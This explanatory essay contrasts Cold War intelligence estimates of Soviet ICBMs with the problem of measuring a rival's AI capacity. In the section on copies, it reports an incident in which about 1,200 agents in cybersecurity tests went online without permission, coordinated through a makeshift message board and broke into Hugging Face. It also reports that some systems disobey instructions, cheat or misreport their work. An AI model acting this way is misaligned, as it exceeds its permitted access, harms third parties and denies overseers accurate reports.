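# Where AI breaks the analogy with Cold War weapons intelligence

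## How the United States estimated Soviet weapons, and why AI is compared to them

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War and ended in 1991. Both countries built nuclear weapons and the aircraft, submarines and missiles to deliver them, and the Soviet government kept almost everything about its programme secret. American officials still had to decide what weapons to buy, so the intelligence agencies produced estimates of Soviet weapons and plans. These estimates were judgements based on incomplete evidence, and the analysts said how sure they were.

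Analysts today similarly want to know how capable a rival's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, and how far ahead or behind the rival is. Many writers on AI policy look to the nuclear age for guidance because AI, too, could bring large benefits and large dangers, and because two great powers are again competing. But AI is software built mostly by private companies, while the Cold War methods were developed for large metal objects that belonged to a government.

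### The National Intelligence Estimate

The agencies' most authoritative product was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an agreed written judgement on a single question, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in two years' time. The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), submitted each one. The CIA prepared it with the intelligence offices of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff, and with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The heads of these bodies sat on the United States Intelligence Board, which had to concur. (The FBI had a seat too, and abstained on Soviet missiles because they lay outside its jurisdiction.)

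An agency that disagreed with an estimate could record its own view in a footnote, with its own numbers if it had them, and readers at the White House got the footnote along with the main text. These footnotes became numerous in estimates of Soviet missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, counts 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate alone.

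Sherman Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting. For the missile estimates he borrowed Edward Proctor, a CIA economist, who did most of the work on the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. It was numbered NIE 11-8-59, though the Intelligence Board didn't approve it until February 1960. Proctor drew on an interagency committee for guided missiles, on the CIA's own missile analysts under Roland Inlow, and on the Hyland Panel, a group of engineers and missile officers whom the Director, Allen Dulles, had asked to review the evidence. The staff was small, but the bigger problem was a lack of evidence. Inlow told Dulles in February 1960 that the equivalent of ten to twelve full-time analysts in his part of the CIA worked on where the Soviets were deploying missiles, and that doubling or tripling the number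 probably wouldn't speed up the work much in the next year or two.

### Photographs, signals, tests and agents

The earliest evidence came from émigrés, returnees and an occasional defector. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA study by Bird and Bird, they could describe the Soviet rocket programme's past but knew little about current work. Their partial accounts still helped the agencies decide where to point their instruments.

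Those instruments followed the missile tests. The Air Force set up a large radar at Diyarbakir in Turkey to watch the Soviet range at Kapustin Yar, and other stations intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers in flight. In 1959 the Hyland Panel used such data to estimate that the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. Both figures were right, but the panel's estimate of the engines' thrust, 750,000 pounds, was a quarter too low. Signals intelligence also left gaps. Dulles told the Senate in January 1960 that about 20 percent of Soviet ICBM tests failed after launch, but that the CIA did not know how many failed on the pad.

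The CIA photographed Soviet territory from the U-2, a spy plane. In August 1957 it photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, first from a distance and later that month from directly overhead, two days after the Soviet government announced a successful ICBM test. The flights were politically dangerous, and President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the missile controversy. They ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph targets that included two suspected ICBM sites.

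CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, replaced the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958, and it failed repeatedly until the fourteenth attempt succeeded in August 1960. Bird and Bird write that this single mission yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

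Agents were the last source. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. Over two years he supplied material that filled more than 8,000 translated pages, mostly from secret Soviet Ministry of Defence documents. In spring 1961 he told his handlers that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent, and that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the world to think otherwise. Parkinson and Potter do not think his word alone would have settled the matter, but it supported an idea that most of the agencies still found hard to accept.

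### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union seemed to be building a large force of strategic bombers, aircraft with the range to carry nuclear bombs to the United States. The supposed American shortfall became known as the bomber gap, but later CIA analysis showed that it did not exist. By February 1960 the National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 135 heavy bombers in mid-1960, rising to 150 by mid-1961 and then slowly declining to 120 by mid-1964. The services still disagreed about the future. In an advance copy of the estimate's conclusions, the Air Force expected 200 heavy bombers in 1964 and the Army expected 75. The estimate of the current force was fairly firm because the agencies had good information on aircraft production and on the units that flew the planes, but they lacked good information on missile production and missile units.

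The missile gap began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and in October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the American agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an "extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. Khrushchev encouraged this view. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

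The test flights pointed to a slower programme. By November 1958 the Hyland Panel had counted ten firings at Tyuratam, and it expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959 there had been only fifteen. The panel concluded that the Soviets were proceeding at a "deliberate" pace and would deploy no more than 400 to 500 missiles, perhaps by late 1962. The agencies adopted the idea of a deliberate pace, and in NIE 11-8-59 they projected 35 launchers (pads with their equipment) for mid-1960, 140 to 200 for mid-1961, 250 to 350 for mid-1962 and 350 to 450 for mid-1963.

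These were projections of a programme that nobody had seen. The agencies derived the low end of the range from the output of one missile factory and the high end from two. They also calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would want for various kinds of attack, and warned in the foreword that the result was very sensitive to their assumptions. The Army and Navy leaned towards the low end for mid-1961, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards the high end. The Air Force dissented from the estimate for later years. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 launchers by mid-1963.

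Dulles defended the new figures before a joint session of two Senate panels on 29 January 1960. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired both, asked why the agencies had changed the "yardstick" for the threat, since a year earlier the Secretary of Defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Stung by the hearing, Dulles ordered a new review of the evidence. An interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none of the others probable, four possible and twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or worse.

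In the next estimate, the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site and had therefore relied partly on general reasoning about Soviet strategy and production habits. They replaced the earlier single range with three possible programmes, and each agency chose the one it believed. The CIA's choice led to 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Army and Navy's to 200 and the Air Force's to 700. For mid-1961, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the corresponding figures as 150, 50 and 200.

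By the date of those notes, 8 May 1961, the CIA had cut its own figure to between 50 and 100. The full estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), followed in June with the same range in its main text and three dissents. The Army and Navy now thought the Soviets had "a few" launchers. The State Department's intelligence chief estimated 75 to 125 and also wanted the agencies to print the largest force the evidence could not rule out, which he put at 200. The Air Force thought they had at least 120.

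Satellite photographs then changed the estimates. In June and July 1961 CORONA cameras caught ICBM launch complexes under construction, which analysts could recognise because they closely resembled installations at the test range. The photographs also showed that many suspected areas held no missiles. In September the agencies issued the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for a token force at Tyuratam and perhaps one complex in the north, at Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for a few complexes that the cameras had missed, since the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers.

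The table compares each body's estimate of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, except that the majority figure in the last row is for September.

| Estimate | CIA or agreed text | Army and Navy | State Department | Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | towards 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | towards the high side of 150–200 | 200 |
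| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | 75–125 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | no dissent | about 50 |

The true number was four, in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter take this figure from a study the agencies made later in the 1960s, when they could reconstruct the whole Soviet programme. The February 1960 projection for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, and even the September 1961 range, which ended the affair, was too high. The agencies overestimated mainly because they believed the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely, but the Soviets had decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. The September estimate did well on mid-1963, forecasting 75 to 125 launchers when the Soviets had 91. The CIA had favoured a forecast of 400 in August 1960, and the Air Force 700.

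The missile gap favored the United States. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States led the Soviet Union in deployed ICBMs in 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

### Five conditions behind the method

The agencies got the number badly wrong for two years, then got it nearly right within a few months with much the same people. They could recover because the weapons were physical objects that belonged to a state and could be observed despite being secret. Outsiders could watch the tests, and analysts could count a force once the Soviets had deployed it.

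The size of the SS-6 missile greatly helped analysts narrow down where it could be launched. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, it could probably travel long distances only by rail, and each missile needed at least five large rail tank cars of propellant. According to the June 1961 CIA text, any launch site therefore had to be near a railway line and have heavy equipment around it. Analysts could use a map to rule out much of the Soviet Union before they had any photographs.

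State ownership meant that there was one programme to estimate. A single leadership set the goals, and government factories built the missiles. Analysts had traced the prototypes to Plant 88 in Kaliningrad, near Moscow, and thought series production was most likely in the city of Kuybyshev. They could calculate that a factory making 10 to 15 missiles a month would have supplied the Soviet forces with 125 to 200 by mid-1961. The arithmetic was sound, but it gave only an upper limit, and the Soviets had far fewer. Even the bitter quarrel with the Air Force was about the intentions of one government.

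To hide their missile programme, Soviet authorities withheld the names of the test ranges long after Western newspapers were printing them, moved missile equipment at night, harassed or rerouted Western observers, and gave missile personnel masking addresses so that their private telegrams would not reveal where they served. Still, a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to bring into service, and hundreds of men worked on it for much of that time. Based on other Soviet construction programmes, US intelligence agencies expected to need a year, and sometimes two, to learn the scale of a new programme. They could therefore hope to find out about a site at roughly the time it entered service.

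Missile tests were harder to hide than launch sites, because an ICBM had to fly thousands of miles to be tested at full range. Soviet missiles flew from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula on the Pacific coast. Up to mid-1960, about 80 percent of those that left the pad performed properly. In the first four months of 1961 the Soviets fired ten, their highest rate yet, and only six reached the target area. The agencies inferred that the Soviets were using redesigned parts, inexperienced crews or perhaps a new missile. There was in fact a new missile, the SS-7. But the tests could not show how many missiles were deployed. In June 1961, analysts used the same record of firings and new launch pads to construct three different histories of deployment, one with hardly any missiles in the field before that year.

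The remaining method was to count launchers. The August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate explains in a footnote that the launcher was a good unit because each one comes with guidance equipment, fuelling and storage facilities, test gear and housing, so the number of launchers measures the effort behind the whole system. Counting worked first for shorter-range missiles. By September 1961 the agencies had firmly identified about 50 fixed sites with some 200 pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine, and had given up their earlier view that these missiles moved about with mobile units. Counting was impossible for ICBMs until the summer of 1961, and the three services' very different figures date from before then.

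### What an AI analyst is looking at

AI models are programs that acquire their abilities through training on large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so security specialists worry about theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, that stopping a determined foreign state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

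A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, and adding one requires more computing power but not a factory. Most people use a model through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The same weights can do much more with a good scaffold than with a poor one. This complication had no close parallel in the estimates of Soviet launchers.

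### The argument over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that study nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The works give broadly similar reasons for the comparison. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and the competition between the United States and China recalls the Cold War arms race.

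Some people who compare AI to nuclear weapons want to copy nuclear institutions. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and colleagues proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would restrict the supply of advanced computer chips much as governments restrict bomb material. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence. They suggest that states able to sabotage each other's AI facilities might deter one another from a bid for dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in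 every kind of cognitive work.

Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that even with security as tight as at the Los Alamos laboratory, key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the failed postwar plans for international control of atomic energy and also came to distrust secrecy, but because it damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

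Hardly any of this concerns intelligence work. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about estimating what a rival has. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closer. She considers what the American government would need if it took over AGI development, without saying whether it should. Her proposals include a division to track adversaries' progress and prepare plans in case one of them builds AGI or steals model weights. She also suggests a version of CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. Within a year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

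Critics mostly object that the two technologies are too different. Kaushik (2023), Klyman and Piliero (2024) and Sepasspour (2023) point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Matthijs Maas, although he draws on nuclear history himself, gives the same reason for not calling the competition in AI as a whole an arms race. Stewart (2023) stresses that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Several critics add that companies and other non-state actors do much of the AI research. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note that people disagree about what the risks of AI are, and Sepasspour notes that AI is developing quickly and on an uncertain course.

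Hatz answers that much of the analogy's value does not depend on the two cases being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing how they differ. It also shows what is unlikely to work for AI, including policies that succeeded for missiles. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals respectable, because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

This is a convincing defence of reading nuclear history, but a much weaker case for borrowing the estimators' method. The method depends on the likeness between AI and Soviet weapons, and the critics' objections concern almost exactly the conditions that made it work. If AI is digital and hard to detect, analysts lose evidence such as railway spurs and construction crews. If companies build it, the evidence doesn't come from a single programme. If it moves fast, learning the scale of an effort one or two years late does far more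 harm than it did during the Cold War, when the delay was tolerable because a launch complex took just as long to build. And a general-purpose technology has no obvious equivalent of the launcher, the one unit that the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA could agree on even when they disagreed about the number.

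## Choosing what to measure when there is no deployed force to count

The launcher worked as a unit of measurement because it was large enough for a camera to find and took so long to build that a month-old count was still roughly right. Counting launchers also let analysts estimate how many warheads could be on their way to the United States in the first hour of a war, because in 1961 a Soviet ICBM launcher held one missile with one warhead.

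A finished launcher was also evidence that the Soviet military had absorbed the weapon, because it came with crews and equipment. Analysts therefore didn't need to estimate separately whether the missiles were useful to the Soviets.

### What the launcher count missed

The count was always a proxy for the damage a force could do, and it was a good one only while each launcher had one missile and each missile carried one warhead. Over the next two decades, engineers on both sides built weapons that met neither condition.

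A launcher can fire twice if the crew has a spare missile. Gas pushed some later Soviet ICBMs, including the SS-18, out of their silos before the main engine lit, so the silos could be used again. Reloading would still have been slow, and how much the spare missiles mattered depended on how long people expected a nuclear war to last.

Mobile missiles were harder to count from satellite photographs, because a photograph shows where a truck was on one day. The Soviet Union put the intermediate-range SS-20 on road vehicles in the 1970s and the SS-25, an ICBM, on them in the 1980s. An analyst who saw ten vehicles in one place and ten in another a week later could not easily tell whether there were ten or twenty.

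The largest error came from missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for the SS-18, and American and Soviet negotiators eventually counted ten warheads for each. An analyst using the 1961 equation, with one warhead per launcher, would have reported 308 warheads when the figure was 3,080. Photographs of a closed silo don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, and in the late 1960s the agencies had already quarrelled over what the SS-9 carried.

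Treaty negotiators dealt with these problems by agreeing on conventions. The interim agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers and did not limit warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the US Senate, banned systems for rapid reloading. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, the treaty also counted every launcher for that type as having them, whatever was actually inside. START, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. It counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as a single warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

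Nuclear arms control agreements mostly did not limit spare missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that "deployed" in these agreements usually meant ready to launch, so a weapon in a warehouse with no quick way to launch it did not count. At first each side checked the other's numbers mainly with satellites. Later each side also declared the numbers, types and locations of its weapons, and the other sent inspectors. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems.

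Inspectors could settle even awkward cases by measurement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two had an identical first stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

Some arms-control counting rules were deliberately inaccurate, such as counting a bomber as one weapon when everyone knew it could carry more. The rules were useful because two governments had agreed on something both could check and had settled in advance what to assume about the part they couldn't see. Someone estimating a rival's AI has no partner to agree with, but can still settle the assumptions in writing before making the estimate.

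### Why models, users and downloads are poor substitutes

The number of models a country has is a poor measure of how much AI it can field, because one set of weights can supply any number of copies. A country with one excellent model and many chips can field far more copies than a country with five excellent models and few chips. Analysts may still be drawn to counting models because companies already publish them, and each new model has a name and a date, like a new type of missile.

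User numbers measure public demand. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated from mid-2025 data that ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day. That figure indicates something about OpenAI's business and a little about its hardware, but not what the same hardware could do if the company or a government gave it other work. A model that a developer holds back has hardly any users, yet it might be the one that matters most. Downloads of open-weight models are an even worse measure, because one download can supply thousands of copies in a data centre and another can end up on a laptop too weak to run the model.

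Copies also have no fixed mission. Crews could aim a missile at a different city, but it was still a weapon. An operator can take copies that were answering customers' questions, give them new instructions and tools, and have them searching software for security holes within minutes, without building or moving anything. Sometimes copies change what they are doing without being told to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents (copies that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps) to take cybersecurity tests separately from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside count that listed them under "testing" would have been correct beforehand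 but would no longer have described what they were doing.

### What one copy can do

Without a single thing to count, an analyst has to estimate several linked quantities: what one copy can do, how many copies can run at once, how far soldiers and intelligence officers have built them into their work, and what effect follows. A launcher count covered most of these at once. For AI, each quantity needs its own evidence, and a low value for one limits the effect of the others, so a million copies have no military effect if no military unit uses them.

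Evidence for the first link is plentiful, though much of it comes from the developers. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". People still direct the system, but it can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced scientist days. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete tasks in AI research and development (R&D) that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They also report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

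Outsiders can check part of this by testing models, but they cannot test the ones a company uses only internally. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A radar in Turkey could detect a Soviet missile test whether or not Moscow wanted it seen. An AI developer decides how much evidence to release, and it has commercial reasons to publish its successes.

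### How many copies can run

The second link is the one that lends itself to arithmetic. AI models run on accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of calculation, and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an analyst knows how many tokens the chips can produce and how many each agent uses, the number of agents follows:

copies = accelerators × share assigned × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per agent

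Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a rival has 100,000 accelerators, each produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. Together the chips produce 100 million tokens a second, enough to run 2 million agents. If the rival assigns only a tenth of the chips to running agents, the number drops to 200,000. If its engineers then switch to a model that needs a fifth of the computing per token, the number rises to 1 million without any change that a satellite could photograph.

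Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator that Epoch AI uses as a common unit) for running models. Epoch AI estimates 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day from the size of GPT-5 and the computing each token needs. Combining this with an estimate from ChatGPT's traffic gives a median of about 19 trillion. That is roughly 460 tokens a second for each H100, with a range from about 240 to 2,400. The assumption of 1,000 tokens a second was therefore plausible but more than twice the median.

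| Case, for 100,000 accelerators | Tokens per second each | Share assigned | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 1,000 | all | 2,000,000 |
| Fewer chips assigned | 1,000 | a tenth | 200,000 |
| Fewer chips, model five times as efficient | 5,000 | a tenth | 1,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, low | 240 | all | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI, median | 460 | all | 920,000 |
| Epoch AI, high | 2,400 | all | 4,800,000 |
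| Epoch AI, median, fewer chips assigned | 460 | a tenth | 92,000 |

Much of the spread comes from how fast the chips run in practice. Epoch AI assumes that they reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed when running models, and that range alone changes the answer sixfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives part of the reason. A chip first processes the prompt and then produces the answer one token at a time, and the speed of each stage is limited by either the calculation or the movement of data, whichever is slower. The balance shifts with the number of requests a chip handles together, so analysts can't look up a fixed number of tokens per chip even when they know its type.

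The number of agents that a given amount of computing capacity can run also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. An analyst who counted chips perfectly at both dates but kept the old throughput figure would have missed more than 40 percent of the later capacity to run agents.

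It is even less certain how much human labor a copy can replace. Epoch AI tried two conversions for OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also notes that an older method, which divides the computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000. These conversions differ by a factor of 800 for one company with one stock of chips, whereas the agencies' widest disagreement in August 1960 over launchers in mid-1961 was a factor of four.

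Epoch AI cautions that this would not let OpenAI replace 7 million employees, since there are many tasks the models can't do however many tokens they spend. Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation and estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level in AI R&D at running costs like today's, one developer's current chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

Anthropic's figure from September 2026 is much smaller, at about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. At 50 tokens a second each, those agents would need about 3,300 H100s at Epoch AI's median throughput, which is under one percent of the chips Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI for running models. An analyst needs both figures but should always list them separately, because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers only one platform, so it is a lower bound on the agents the company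 was running, while the calculation above gives the most agents that a stock of chips could support if it did nothing else.

Agents may also need far more hardware than the chips that generate their tokens. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes experiments in which teams of agents worked on technical problems. For one task, writing efficient code for AI chips, a team of 100 agents needed 100 isolated machines to work in, 100 H100s to check the results and 40 H200s (a later Nvidia chip), all at once for 12 hours. That is 1.4 accelerators per agent. For similar work, 100,000 accelerators would support about 70,000 agents, compared with 2 million under the starting assumptions. But an agent that spends most of its time waiting for ordinary programs to finish uses fewer than 50 tokens a second, so the same chips can support more agents.

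Forecasts have to make the same choices. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many accelerators manufacturers can make. They conclude that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones, though slow data-centre construction could delay their deployment. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run 1 million copies of an AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Their output would equal that of 50 million copies at human speed, so the number of copies means little without their speed.

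The chip count is itself an estimate. Isabel Juniewicz estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in a study summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Her median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. A national total also doesn't show how much computing power goes to the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

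### From running copies to military effect

Estimates of adoption rest on much thinner evidence. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported in 2026 that armed forces take years to absorb AI and gain a battlefield advantage from it, so a lead of a few months between models means little militarily. The article relies on interviews, not adoption data, but the obstacles it names are concrete. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says the main difficulty is getting from a prototype to trusted use. Soldiers need clean data, secure places to run the software, clear authority to act on its output, and connections to older systems that weren't designed for it. Many military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into a weapon or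 a sensor under that contract.

Public evidence of a rival's military use of AI consists of scattered cases. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank cited by The Cipher Brief, reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models in modernising its health-care system. This shows some adoption, but health care is far removed from military command. Outsiders will struggle to measure China's progress, since even governments find it hard to measure their own. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure its progress in linking its forces through a shared command network, in which AI is meant to organise incoming information.

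Slow adoption would make the analyst's work easier. If it takes years to retrain staff, connect old systems and rewrite procedures, analysts have time to notice, much as they had time to notice a launch complex being built. But Estes doubts that everyone will be equally slow. He thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them into operation fastest, and a three-month gap between models could quickly vanish. The Cipher Brief also quotes a security specialist who points to Ukraine, where forces have adapted drones with AI during a war.

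The years-long estimate also fits some uses much better than others. An AI system that helps fly aircraft has to go through procurement, testing and training. AI copies that attack computer networks can work from the data centre where they already run, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no military unit to adopt them. A single figure for "military adoption time" would hide this difference, so estimates should give a separate figure for each use.

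Cold War analysts could use physics to estimate the last link, from use to effect. They knew roughly what a warhead of a given size would destroy, and could work out how many missiles an attack on a set of targets would need. No such formula gives the effect of a thousand extra intelligence analysts, human or AI. The closest thing to a measurement comes from AI research. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity called the returns to research effort, r, which describes what would happen if AI did all the research and each improvement added to the AI workforce. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. At 1, progress continues at the same pace, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical data, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

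Taken at face value, those numbers mean that a rival who puts many copies to work on AI research gets a self-reinforcing effect. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the models stylised. Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some research can't proceed in parallel. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of virtual researchers may run into a ceiling, because someone or something has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. So an analyst can't simply carry the millions from the copies calculation through to the end of the chain.

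### Proposals for measuring national AI power

Several authors have tried to compress all this into one number or scorecard. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closest to counting launchers, because it takes combat aircraft as its model. Air forces sort jets into generations, and a small fleet of the newest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. The paper proposes measuring a country's AI power by its total computing power for AI, in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations a second), and by the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. It calls these measures notional.

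Measuring quality as well as quantity corrects the mistake of counting chips alone. But while a second fighter adds to a force, a second frontier model of similar ability adds no copies unless there are more chips to run it. The amount of computing power also leaves the number of copies uncertain. If the 100,000 accelerators in the example were H100s, they would provide about 0.2 zettaFLOPS, for which the table gives anywhere from 92,000 to 4.8 million copies.

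Broader indices include more than technical capability. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) compares the United States with Chinese regions on a weighted index in which industry and the economy count for 20 percent, technical performance for 15 and AI for science for 10. Under these weights, a country can gain more from a larger AI market than from better models. That may be reasonable for economic policy, but it is odd for a threat estimate. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) rejects a single metric and rates the two countries in seven areas, from hardware and energy to military use. It states that the ratings are its authors' own judgements, which makes the scorecard more honest than a weighted sum reported to two decimal places, though harder for others to reproduce.

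Other indices measure readiness. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, calculates an "Effective Cognitive Population" for 144 countries by weighting each country's population by its human capital and then by its AI infrastructure and regulation. The formula lets the AI part at most double a country's score, a limit Shin presents as a normalisation rather than an estimate of what AI adds. The index doesn't count copies of AI systems. The version of the OECD's AI index that *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses covers 38 countries but omits China, the main rival of the United States.

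*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises national AI rankings more generally. A ranking measures how far a country conforms to its creators' idea of a mature AI nation, and governments then start trying to score well on it. A country could therefore rise in the ranking by writing the right policy documents. Launcher counts did not have this problem, because the Soviet Union could not raise its count by adopting an American definition of a missile force.

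### Whether the capacity to run copies is a countable force

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* grants that software leaves nothing to weigh or count, but notes that computing power leaves a measurable footprint, which inspectors might track much as they track nuclear material. Accelerators are physical and expensive, and companies keep large numbers of them in buildings that need a lot of electricity. If copies of a model are the force, then the capacity to run them looks like the equivalent of Cold War launchers. Baker partly shows how a count might work. He proposes mechanisms on the chips themselves, together with inspections, and argues that after substantial preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those that negotiators overcame for nuclear weapons.

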